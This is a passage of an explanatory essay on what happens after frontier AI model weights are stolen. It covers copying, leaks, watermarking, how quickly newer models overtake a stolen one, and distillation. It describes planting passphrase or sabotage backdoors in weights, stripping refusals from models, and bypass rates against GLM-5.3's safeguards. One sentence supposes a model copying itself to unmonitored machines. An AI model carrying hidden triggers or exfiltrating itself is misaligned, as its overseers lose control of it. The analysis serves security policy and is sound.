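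A thief also couldn't have discovered from the file that the company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on impossible tasks, where the only rewarded response was to stop. Staff found the other more pleasant to use, and the company released that one, which it now considers a mistake. When the company later trained a version with more of these exercises, the biased reasoning became milder, averaging about 2.8 on a ten-point scale against 4.1 for Mythos 5. The company started that version from a copy saved halfway through training, which a thief with only the finished model wouldn't have.

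### The 737 MAX

Aircraft can have hidden defects too. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and the pilots' manuals didn't mention it. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The same thing happened in March 2019 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board. Both aircraft were only a few months old, and the defect had been there since delivery.

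Aviation can't rule out hidden flaws by counting clean trials either. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and by the formula above, showing that would take three billion hours of accident-free testing. Engineers instead analyse the design and work out what happens if each part fails. In that analysis for MCAS, Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds.

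The difference shows in how the fault was found and fixed. Flight recorders preserved the sensor readings and the commands to the tail, so investigators could see within weeks what had pushed the nose down. Nine days after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to switch off the motor involved. In the second crash, the Ethiopian crew did switch it off, but they were flying too fast to adjust the tail by hand. Regulators then grounded the fleet. In November 2020, the FAA required new software that compares two sensors, acts only once each time it is triggered and leaves the pilots with enough control to overcome it. Engineers could read the old code, change the faulty logic and check the result line by line.

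Anthropic's September assessment resembles the 2018 directive. It describes a dangerous condition and some procedures that help, and a thief can read it, just as an embargoed airline could have followed the directive. The equivalent of the 2020 directive would be Mythos 5.1, which a thief doesn't get, much as an airline without support doesn't get new software from Boeing. Boeing's repair removed a known mechanism, but Anthropic found no single root cause for the fault in Mythos 5. The behaviour is less common in Mythos 5.1, but the newer model still did severe harm in a third of the recreated runs.

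A thief may also never hear about a flaw. Aviation regulators have to publish their directives because every operator must follow them. An AI developer that knows of a theft has a reason to keep quiet about any weakness that affects only the stolen copy.

### The developer still has the original

The developer of a stolen model, unlike the owner of a stolen car, still has a copy. As long as the thief hasn't altered the weights, anything the developer learns about its copy is also true of the stolen one. The developer can rerun the model from the same point thousands of times, as the investigation of Mythos 5 did, and it also has the training records, earlier versions and customer reports. The thief can run the same experiments, but has none of this other evidence to suggest where to look for hidden behaviours.

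A developer may also know about a hidden behaviour because it put it there. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee raises the possibility of training a model to respond in a particular way only to a secret passphrase, without suggesting that any company does this. If a suspicious chatbot later appeared online, the developer could enter the passphrase and check for the planted reply. Getting that reply would be strong evidence, because an unrelated model picking tokens at random from gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary would have about one chance in 10^53 of producing a particular sequence of ten.

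The passphrase would have to survive whatever fine-tuning the thief did. Sleeper Agents suggests that it could, but the messier results on Llama suggest that the developer shouldn't count on it. The thief might also find the passphrase with a method like Khilar's, if that works on large models.

The bigger problem is that the developer has to reach the stolen copy. That is easy if the thief sells access to it, but a spy agency would more likely keep it on its own machines. Matsuoka notes that a model on an isolated network cannot "phone home", whatever its weights contain. But if the thief uses the model as an agent that browses the web, the developer could in principle reach it by training the model to visit a certain address whenever it reads the passphrase, putting the passphrase on pages the agent is likely to read, and monitoring the address for visits.

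A developer could use the same technique for sabotage, such as making the model write faulty code. This would be much riskier than an identifying phrase, because paying customers use the same weights. The developer could filter out the trigger in its own service, but if the filter failed or someone leaked the trigger, its customers would be exposed to the backdoor too.

A thief can't rule out either kind of trigger by testing, but can still limit the damage. Matsuoka argues that what a hidden behaviour can do depends on the permissions people give the model, so an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, however it behaves. A thief could let the model draft code and plans for people to check, and keep it away from anything important. These precautions would be sensible, but they would rule out many of the jobs for which a stolen frontier model is most useful.

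## What free copying changes

Iran received 79 Tomcats and could not get more, because the United States had sold the aircraft to no other country and production ended in the early 1990s. After the US Navy retired its own Tomcats in 2006, the Pentagon shredded most of them to keep the parts out of Iran. From then on, Iran's usable fleet could only shrink. Analysts could estimate its size from satellite photographs, and Iran's rivals could plan around the estimate or wait. Nobody can wait for stolen weights to run out, because anyone who has one copy can make more.

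### Thirteen minutes a copy

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary in a data centre, carries 10^10 bits a second:

8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds

Copying the file takes about 13 minutes, if the drives at both ends can keep up, and leaves the original in place. If everyone who has the file passes it to one new person in each round, ten rounds produce 1,024 copies in a little over two hours, and twenty rounds produce more than a million.

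The first copy is the hardest because the thief has to get it out of the developer's network, where a terabyte leaving at full speed might set off an alarm. At 1% of the link's capacity, the transfer would take 22 hours. After that, the thief can copy the weights between machines the developer can't see.

Pirated software works the same way. One person breaks the copy protection, and everyone else downloads the result. Someone who shares a program still has it, whereas Iran couldn't have lent out a Tomcat without losing the use of it. In this respect, stolen weights are like pirated software and unlike embargoed aircraft. Software companies responded to piracy partly by moving programs onto their own servers, where users can't copy them. Developers of closed models already keep the whole model on servers they control, but that no longer prevents copying once the weights are stolen.

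### No recall

If a developer, with help from the police and hosting companies, has a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, and these chances are independent, its chance of deleting all N copies is 0.99^N. That is 37% for 100 copies and 0.004% for 1,000. Losing 99 of 100 aircraft would effectively destroy an air force, but deleting 99 of 100 copies of the weights may achieve almost nothing, because the remaining copy can replace the others.

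In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to approved applicants, mainly researchers. On 3 March someone shared the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. A link appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan, and the same day someone proposed adding the link to Meta's documentation. Three days later Meta asked Hugging Face to remove its copies, and Hugging Face did. Later in March GitHub, a site for sharing code, took down a script for downloading the weights.

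Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. The takedowns made the weights slightly harder to find, but they couldn't remove the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on an ordinary computer. We can't tell how long the leaked copies would have mattered, because in July Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

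The next well-known leak came in late January 2024, when an anonymous user put a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Its prompt format matched that of the French company Mistral, and people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mensch didn't ask Hugging Face to remove it and only suggested that the poster "might consider attribution". By then someone had converted the weights back to an uncompressed format, which can't restore the lost precision but makes a model easier to fine-tune.

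Neither leak is a perfect comparison for the theft of a frontier model. Meta had already given LLaMA to many outsiders, and Mistral no longer cared much about the model it lost. A developer with more at stake would try harder to stop the spread, but anyone with a copy could still easily make more.

### Tracing a copy

A developer can give its model a watermark, a signal that identifies it, to help check later whether a suspicious model found online is its own. Some watermarks come from software that slightly changes which tokens the model picks, but anyone who has the weights can switch that software off. Others are in the weights, either as an unusual response to a particular input or as a pattern of tiny changes across the numbers. If a developer marked the copy in each data centre differently, it could tell which one a leaked file came from. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model had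 a watermark, which may be how the company identified the customer.

Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model, can make current watermarks undetectable. Some watermarks in the weights are sturdier, but they can still fail if someone combines several kinds of tampering or distils the model into a new one.

A developer can also compare the two sets of weights directly. In a simple version of this test, it takes the same block of weights from each model, treats the blocks as long lists of numbers a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

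cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the blocks are identical. If the models were trained separately, it should be close to zero, typically about 1/√n for blocks of n weights. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that is 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the result stays close to 1, which makes the relationship between the models obvious. Serious tests are more elaborate, partly because a thief can reorder a network's internal units without changing its output.

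According to Casper and colleagues, testing whether two models are related takes little computation, but charting the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A developer looking for one stolen model only has to compare its own weights with those of each suspected copy. Current methods still have trouble with models merged from several parents and models whose origins someone has deliberately hidden.

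The developer's larger difficulty is getting the suspect's weights, which a spy agency won't provide. If the developer can only send the model questions, it must rely on a planted passphrase or on newer tests that work from a model's answers. In 2025, Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families and found no mention of any method for tracing copies, though some developers may use one without saying so. A conclusive match gives the developer grounds for a takedown request or a lawsuit, and its government grounds for sanctions, but it doesn't delete any copies.

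### One theft, many users

Stealing a frontier model may take a state's intelligence service, but once the file is public, its users need far less skill, because they can wait for someone else to get the model running and remove its refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 carried labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. The site removed one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but many remained.

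Other adaptations spread in the same way. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a growing layer of organisations between developers and users that compress, fine-tune and repackage models. The best example is Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face had counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen by August 2026, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Many are conversions to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same data, counts 28,531 of these conversions. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of them, so outsiders made more than 99%.

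Someone who repairs a leaked model can upload the result, and everyone else can download it within hours. If a mechanic in Tehran works out how to repair a worn aircraft part without Boeing's support, the next airline still has to make or buy that part.

Users of these repackaged models have to trust everyone who modified them or passed them on. Casper and colleagues point out that when many people have modified a model in turn, any of them could have added a backdoor, and it is harder to establish who was responsible. Pirated programs carry the same risk, since whoever broke the copy protection may also have added malware.

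Download counts are large but hard to interpret. Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads of Qwen over six months, Fortune (2026) reported, and Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* puts Hugging Face's count for Qwen at 2.045 billion, about a third below Alibaba's. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers only about 1,500 leading language models, found that their total downloads grew from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later.

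Download counts don't measure how many people use a model or how many copies remain. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a model every night for testing adds 365 downloads a year. The count can also be too low, because a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of employees, and it leaves out files copied between private drives.

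About three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data were also of small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights. Across all of Hugging Face, models with more than 100 billion weights account for 1% of downloads, according to The AI Wire. A stolen frontier model would probably be that large. Many people could download it, since a terabyte takes about 22 hours on a 100-megabit home connection, but few could run it well.

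### The same flaws in every copy

A thief or a group of users with many copies also has many copies of each defect. Suppose an air force has 100 aircraft, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one fails each year. The chance that none fails in a given year is 37%, and the chance that all fail is 1 in 10^200.

If 100 copies of a stolen model share a hidden behaviour, there might be a 1% chance each year that something, such as a date, triggers it in all of them. The average would be one failure a year, the same as for 100 aircraft that each have an independent 1% chance of failing, but the copies would all fail together. Over 20 years, an air force would lose about 18 of its original aircraft and could adjust as it went along. The model's users would have an 18% chance of every copy failing at once, probably without warning.

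Most real cases lie between these extremes. If n units each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance in the number of failures is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The square root of this variance is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. It is about 1 for the 100 aircraft, where ρ = 0, and about 10 for the 100 copies, where ρ = 1. Copies that read different documents and do different jobs would not all meet a trigger phrase on the same day, so their ρ would be lower. But even a ρ of 0.1 makes the standard deviation more than three times as large as for the aircraft.

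Aircraft can share flaws too. Every 737 MAX had the same faulty software, and regulators grounded them all. A flaw in Pratt & Whitney's engines affected airlines around the world. But much of what goes wrong with an old jet, such as a crack or a worn seal, depends on that jet's own history. Copies of a model's weights have no such history and stay identical until someone changes one.

Using one copy of a stolen model to check another's work is risky because both may well miss the same errors, in which case the second check adds nothing. By comparison, two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of errors would both miss only 0.01%. A thief could use an unrelated open-weight model as the reviewer, although it would probably be less capable than the stolen one.

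Copying also makes shared flaws easier to fix once they are found. Airlines had to take engines off their aircraft and inspect the parts, while a thief who finds a trigger can add a filter for it or repair the weights, then send the fix to every machine in minutes.

### Reasons to keep a stolen model secret

A thief can share the file at no cost, but may not want to. In a quick blog post, Banerjee considers what different thieves would do, reasoning from their incentives rather than from evidence about actual cases. The main argument against a state publishing the weights is that this would reveal who stole them from an American company, or at least prompt people to investigate. Developers would respond by tightening their security, and the state might not be able to steal from them again.

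Banerjee doubts there is much money in a stolen model either. A country such as Russia has too few chips to sell access more cheaply than OpenAI does. It might sell the file to another government for $100 million or more, but only a country in the race to build advanced AI is likely to pay that much. Good open-weight models also reduce the value of a stolen one. Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal is an unreleased one, especially one that speeds up AI research. A thief would want to keep that advantage private.

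An activist who believes that all models should be public would publish stolen weights, though Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that such a person could get past a leading company's defences. The model itself is another possible thief, since it might copy itself to machines its developer doesn't monitor.

A thief who keeps a stolen model secret gets none of the free conversion and repair work that volunteers did for LLaMA and Qwen. The secret copy can also leak. If 50 people can copy it, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within ten years is about 40%. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked its model, and a spy agency's staff and contractors could also leak a stolen one.

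The WannaCry worm spread using an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly kept secret for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and WannaCry appeared a month later. Similarly, even if the first holder of a stolen model tries to keep it secret, others may still get it.

### Chips instead of airframes

A file on a shelf does nothing, and each running copy needs chips. A trillion weights at one byte each fill the memory of 13 H100s, so with room for the users' text a thief would probably use 16. The number of copies that can run at once is then

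running copies = chips available / 16

A thief with 1,600 chips can run 100 copies of the model at once, no matter how many copies of the weights file they make. Each running copy can serve many users, but the chips still limit the total amount of work.

Criminals already seem to treat computing time as the scarce resource. In October 2026, a well-known criminal group broke into Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. The intruders reached some development machines through another company's cloud service and ran their own work on them, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that they also gained access to parts of some customers' model weights. Partial weights won't run as they are, because each layer of a model depends on the others.

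林 connects the break-in to "LLMjacking", in which criminals sell access to models that someone else is paying to run. It can cost a victim up to $100,000 in a day. A person with a stolen model and no chips could likewise run it at someone else's expense.

Running a stolen model requires chips, which governments can control in some of the ways they control aircraft. They can restrict chip sales, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which model is running inside, and a thief's chips may do ordinary work for most of the day. Some uses also need very little computing capacity, such as getting help with one attack, which takes a single running copy for a short time.

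The supply of chips also grows, unlike the supply of Tomcats. Compression makes a model easier to run, too. At four bits per weight, the trillion-weight model shrinks to 500 gigabytes, which fits in the ordinary memory of one large server, though it would answer slowly. The AI Wire reports that volunteers have made llama.cpp versions of models with up to about 2.8 trillion weights. A person who downloads a stolen model today and can't run it may be able to run the same file in a few years.

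## How quickly newer models overtake a stolen one

Much better models will probably be free to download by the time an ordinary computer can run a model stolen today. Iran's F-14s were still worth flying decades after delivery, but AI companies now overtake each other's models within months. A stolen model doesn't get worse with age, and becomes obsolete only because other people have better ones.

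### How long a stolen model stays ahead

For a thief, the most important comparison is with open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail closed models, using an index meant for comparing models over several years. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high and counted the days since that closed model's release. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

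The gap, measured in days, grows until a better open-weight model comes out. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also describes a gap that resets with each release cycle.

Suppose a thief had copied Claude Fable 5 on its release day, around 9 June. Fable 5 scored below 337 on Raschka's index, so within 148 days anyone could download a better model. Closed competitors passed it sooner. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts Fable 5 at 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had scored higher.

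Developers release new models faster than open-weight models catch up. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 between November 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of four to eight weeks, according to dates collected by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic updated its Opus model about every ten weeks over the same period. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 12 weeks, and Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later.

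Most other estimates of the gap are longer than Raschka's. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the gap was six months. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and because companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest.

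The gap also depends on the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking in mid-2026 as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

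A thief without a data centre would have a little longer before newer models overtook the stolen one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### What the thief wants from it

A stolen model can be useful because it is better than any free model, can do some particular harm, or speeds up the thief's own AI research. Newer models affect each of these differently.

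The lead over free models disappears first. If open-weight models trail by L months and the thief takes a model a months after its release, then

remaining lead ≈ L − a

If newer models overtake a model four months after its release, a copy stolen one month after release stays ahead for three months. A copy stolen two months before release stays ahead for six. Any weeks the thief spends getting the model to run shorten this lead.

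A stolen model's ability to do harm doesn't fade in the same way. A model that can break into a hospital's network in June can still break into an equally weak one in December. But by then other attackers may be able to do it with a free model, so the theft would add little to the hospital's risk.

Something like this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, although nobody is known to have stolen it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks entirely on its own, and gave access only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities by September. In the paper's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry also ranks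 GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. A thief who took Mythos Preview in April would have had about five months before similar abilities became widely available, so the theft would have brought the danger forward by that long.

Newer models overtake a stolen one only in abilities that someone eventually releases. If every open-weight developer kept a dangerous skill out of its models, a stolen model with that skill could remain unusually dangerous for years.

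The value for AI research can outlast the model. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI is using an unreleased GPT-8 that makes its research five times as fast, and that a state steals it. If a model multiplies the speed of research by k for T months, the thief gains

extra progress = (k − 1) × T

A thief who makes progress at five times the normal speed for four months gains 16 extra months of it. At 1.2 times the normal speed, the gain is less than a month. Banerjee's factor of five is hypothetical, and a thief with fewer chips for experiments than OpenAI might not reach it. But whatever the thief discovers is still useful after a better model comes out. The developer has the same model, so the theft may only stop the thief from falling further behind. A stolen model would help a country more against rivals that have nothing similar.

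Banerjee adds that the weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to build one. An exception would be a model that OpenAI had trained on its internal documents, since the thief could then ask it for trade secrets. In a comment on the post, a reader objected that current models don't reveal such secrets and doubted that developers include them in the training data.

### A falling training cost

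*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a future in which stolen weights lose most of their value. In late 2024, staff at leading companies reportedly said that they had seen only modest gains from scaling pre-training far beyond the size of GPT-4. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 did better on hard problems when it used more computing on each answer. Ord considers what would happen if pre-training stayed near the level of GPT-4 while companies used a hundred times as much computing to produce answers.

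Most new capability would then come from computing that every user has to pay for. The thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and Ord says this cost falls about fourfold a year, because chips and training methods improve. If the original training cost was S, then after t years the theft saves

S / 4^t

For a model that cost $200 million to train, roughly the reported figure for Gemini Ultra, the saving from stealing it falls to $50 million after one year and $12.5 million after two. Anyone who ran the model on the scale of a leading AI service would spend far more on generating answers than they had saved on training.

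At Ord's rate, the saving halves every six months. After four months it is still $126 million, but by then a free open-weight model may do the same job, in which case few people would pay for the stolen one. The commercial value of a theft can therefore fall faster than Ord's formula implies.

Training does seem to be getting cheaper, as Ord assumes. According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher, though it was trained with less than a sixth of the computing. American agencies say DeepSeek used the outputs of American models, so producing the model may have taken more than DeepSeek's own computing.

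The premise that training would stall at GPT-4's level has held up less well. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2023 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. For 2025, it estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about three times as many, and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, about 24 times as many. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, as it did from 2020 to 2024, the increase by the time of Grok 4 would have been more than fortyfold. Growth therefore probably slowed but did not stop, although Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 estimates speculative and has no figures for the leading closed models of 2026.

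Those totals don't separate pre-training from later stages, so progress in pre-training might still have stalled. That wouldn't matter much to a thief, because the stolen weights also contain the results of later training.

Ord also discusses the possibility that companies use the extra computing during training. A model could spend a long time on thousands of maths problems, and the company could train the next model on the best solutions. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. It played games against itself, searched through possible moves to improve on its first guesses, and then trained to predict the moves the search would choose. Repeating this improved its guesses. If language models improve like this, the weights will contain the results of all that computing, and a thief will get them without paying for it.

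The cost of running the model also depends on how much the thief wants to do. AISI simulated attacks on a corporate network in which a model could use up to 100 million tokens. At list prices, one full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. A state could pay for a thousand runs with about $85,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Ord's argument applies better to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers or run a large research programme.

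Extra computing power can't always make up for weaker weights, either. AISI's attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then got stuck, although both had the same token limit. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skills or just couldn't keep to a long plan.

### Weights that keep their value

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo worried that someone could do something terrible with a stolen model however old it was. Ord's point doesn't address that worry because it is about the money a theft saves, so Ord and Nevo can both be right about the same model.

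But the falling training costs Ord describes weaken Nevo's argument over time. If an equally dangerous model costs $12.5 million to train after two years, more groups can make one without stealing anything. Protecting the original weights still delays those groups until then, and how useful the delay is depends on what other people do during it.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disputes the view that protecting AI from foreign spies is hopeless or too expensive. He agrees that many models aren't worth strict protection and that companies can't keep most of their research ideas secret, since an employee can explain one in a sentence or two. But he writes that "there will always be some model weights we want to protect very well", because some will have cost billions of dollars and others will be used for sensitive work or contain information from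 sensitive training data.

A stolen model trained on secret data can stay valuable even after better models come out. For example, an intelligence agency might train a model on secret reports. Companies could release far more capable models the next month, but the stolen one would still contain information that none of them had. It would stay valuable for as long as the secrets were valuable.

Brundage also separates whether today's weights deserve protection from whether to develop ways of protecting them. A company that waits until it has a model worth billions may then need years to build the security.

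### Making a stolen model better

A thief can modify stolen weights, or leave them unchanged and improve what the model does by giving it better tools or more time. A study by Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks they could do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million.

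In the same study, the length of task that the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours takes about 1.8 doublings, or ten months at that pace. A thief with five times as much computing for each task could gain the equivalent of about ten months of progress without changing the weights.

This turns part of Ord's argument around. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for adding the two kinds of computing, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

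effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A hundredfold increase in inference computing is worth a 25-fold increase in pre-training computing. The high cost of inference makes a stolen model less attractive at first, but as chips get cheaper, the thief can improve the model by spending more computing on inference.

But Ord notes that many methods for using extra computing reach a plateau, after which more doesn't help until researchers find a better method. A GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much computing. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length, could use 10,000 times as much as a small earlier model. So how much a stolen model can improve with extra computing depends partly on how its developer trained it.

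The thief can also train the stolen model further, though fine-tuning can have side effects. For example, the thief could buy access to the developer's newest model, collect its answers and train the stolen model on them. This would let a thief with older weights keep up with some of the progress in frontier models.

None of this restores the lead by itself, because the developer and everyone else can also give their newer models more computing power. It matters more to someone with a fixed target, because a model that can't quite attack a particular network in June might be able to in December, with better software and a bigger budget.

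### Targets change too

Defenders can make a stolen model less dangerous by fixing the security holes a thief could use it to exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first so that they could find holes in important software before attackers had a comparable model. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

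Suppose a stolen model can find 1,000 exploitable flaws in a country's critical software, and defenders fix 10% of the remaining ones each month. After a year, about 282 would be left. The model would then do less damage than on the day of the theft, even though it is just as capable.

Programmers keep writing new code with new holes, and some organisations never install their updates. Fixes can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to attack versions that hadn't received them yet. Defences against some other dangers, such as a new biological weapon, would probably improve more slowly than software does.

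A theft also shortens the defenders' head start. If defenders expect five months before attackers get a comparable model, but a spy agency has already stolen the one they use, they may have no head start against that agency and probably wouldn't know it.

### Training on a model's answers instead

A company that wants to catch up with the frontier may not need to steal a model's weights. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is cheap and loses little performance, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). AI companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling someone else's against the owner's terms is disputed.

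In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that distillation is the core of six Chinese firms' AI development and has given them significantly shorter timelines and lower training costs. The agencies allege that the firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and hid where their requests came from by sending them through intermediaries known as transfer stations, using software that switched to another route if one was blocked.

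According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out around 9 June, and AISI wrote that Moonshot had announced it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot trained on Fable 5's answers within about seven weeks of that model's release, presumably late in Kimi K3's training. SCSP scores Kimi K3 at 158, five points below Fable 5.

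At least one detail in the advisory must be wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as common practice, including at American companies. SCSP also warns against assuming that distillation caused a shrinking gap, because Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own.

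Distillation is much cheaper than training from scratch. In 2024, RAND gave half a cent per thousand tokens as an upper figure. A billion tokens would cost $5,000 at that price and $50,000 at ten times that price, although the firm also has to pay for training its own model on them. A firm that distils can also start again whenever a better model appears, unlike someone with a stolen file. According to SCSP, MiniMax, one of the six, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

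A distilled copy may not be as good as the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the president in April 2026 that foreign firms could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also said that the resulting models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both could be true if the copies do well on public tests but less well elsewhere. Brundage had argued earlier that people overstate what distillation can do, and that an attacker would sometimes still want the actual weights.

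Developers can also interfere with distillation. The advisory recommends subtly altering the answers their models give to suspicious accounts, so that a rival trains on worse data. A thief with the weights can generate as many unaltered answers as the available chips allow, and could use them to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

Distillation makes it less worthwhile to steal a model that is already on sale, especially for a firm that mainly wants a competitive product. But an outsider can't distil a model that its developer hasn't released, so distillation does much less to protect an unreleased model that speeds up research, the kind Banerjee considers most worth stealing.

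### Pressure to use it quickly

A thief who wants to stay ahead of everyone else has reason to use a stolen model soon. If the lead lasts four months, spending two of them on software and testing uses up half of it. This is an inference from the measured gaps, since there is no confirmed theft to test it against.

Testing a stolen model for hidden behaviours is hard to speed up. If each test is a task that takes an hour, a thief who can run 100 copies at once can finish 3,000 tests in 30 hours, enough to show that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million tests and nearly three and a half years, by which time the model would be many generations old. A hurried thief would have to accept a greater risk from hidden behaviours or keep the model away from important work, which would also use up the time before newer models overtake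 it.

A government that wants to accelerate its research is in a similar hurry, because with a two-month delay it loses two months of faster work. But someone planning a single attack can wait and test, provided the target doesn't become much harder to attack in the meantime. Such a thief might even prefer to wait for cheaper chips.

Fast releases also make one theft less useful than continued access. At the recent pace of about one release every ten weeks, a thief would have to copy roughly five models a year to keep up with Anthropic alone. If each theft had a 10% chance of discovery, the developer would have a 41% chance of noticing at least one in a year and a 65% chance over two years. An intruder who stayed inside the network would do better than one who had to break in each time. The SolarWinds attackers had access for about 14 months, long enough at this pace to collect six models.

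Banerjee expects developers to tighten security after a theft, but wouldn't be surprised if thieves still got many chances, since security is difficult. It makes sense for a thief who expects only one chance to wait for an especially valuable model, but one who expects several has less reason to wait, because they can replace a disappointing copy with the next one they steal.

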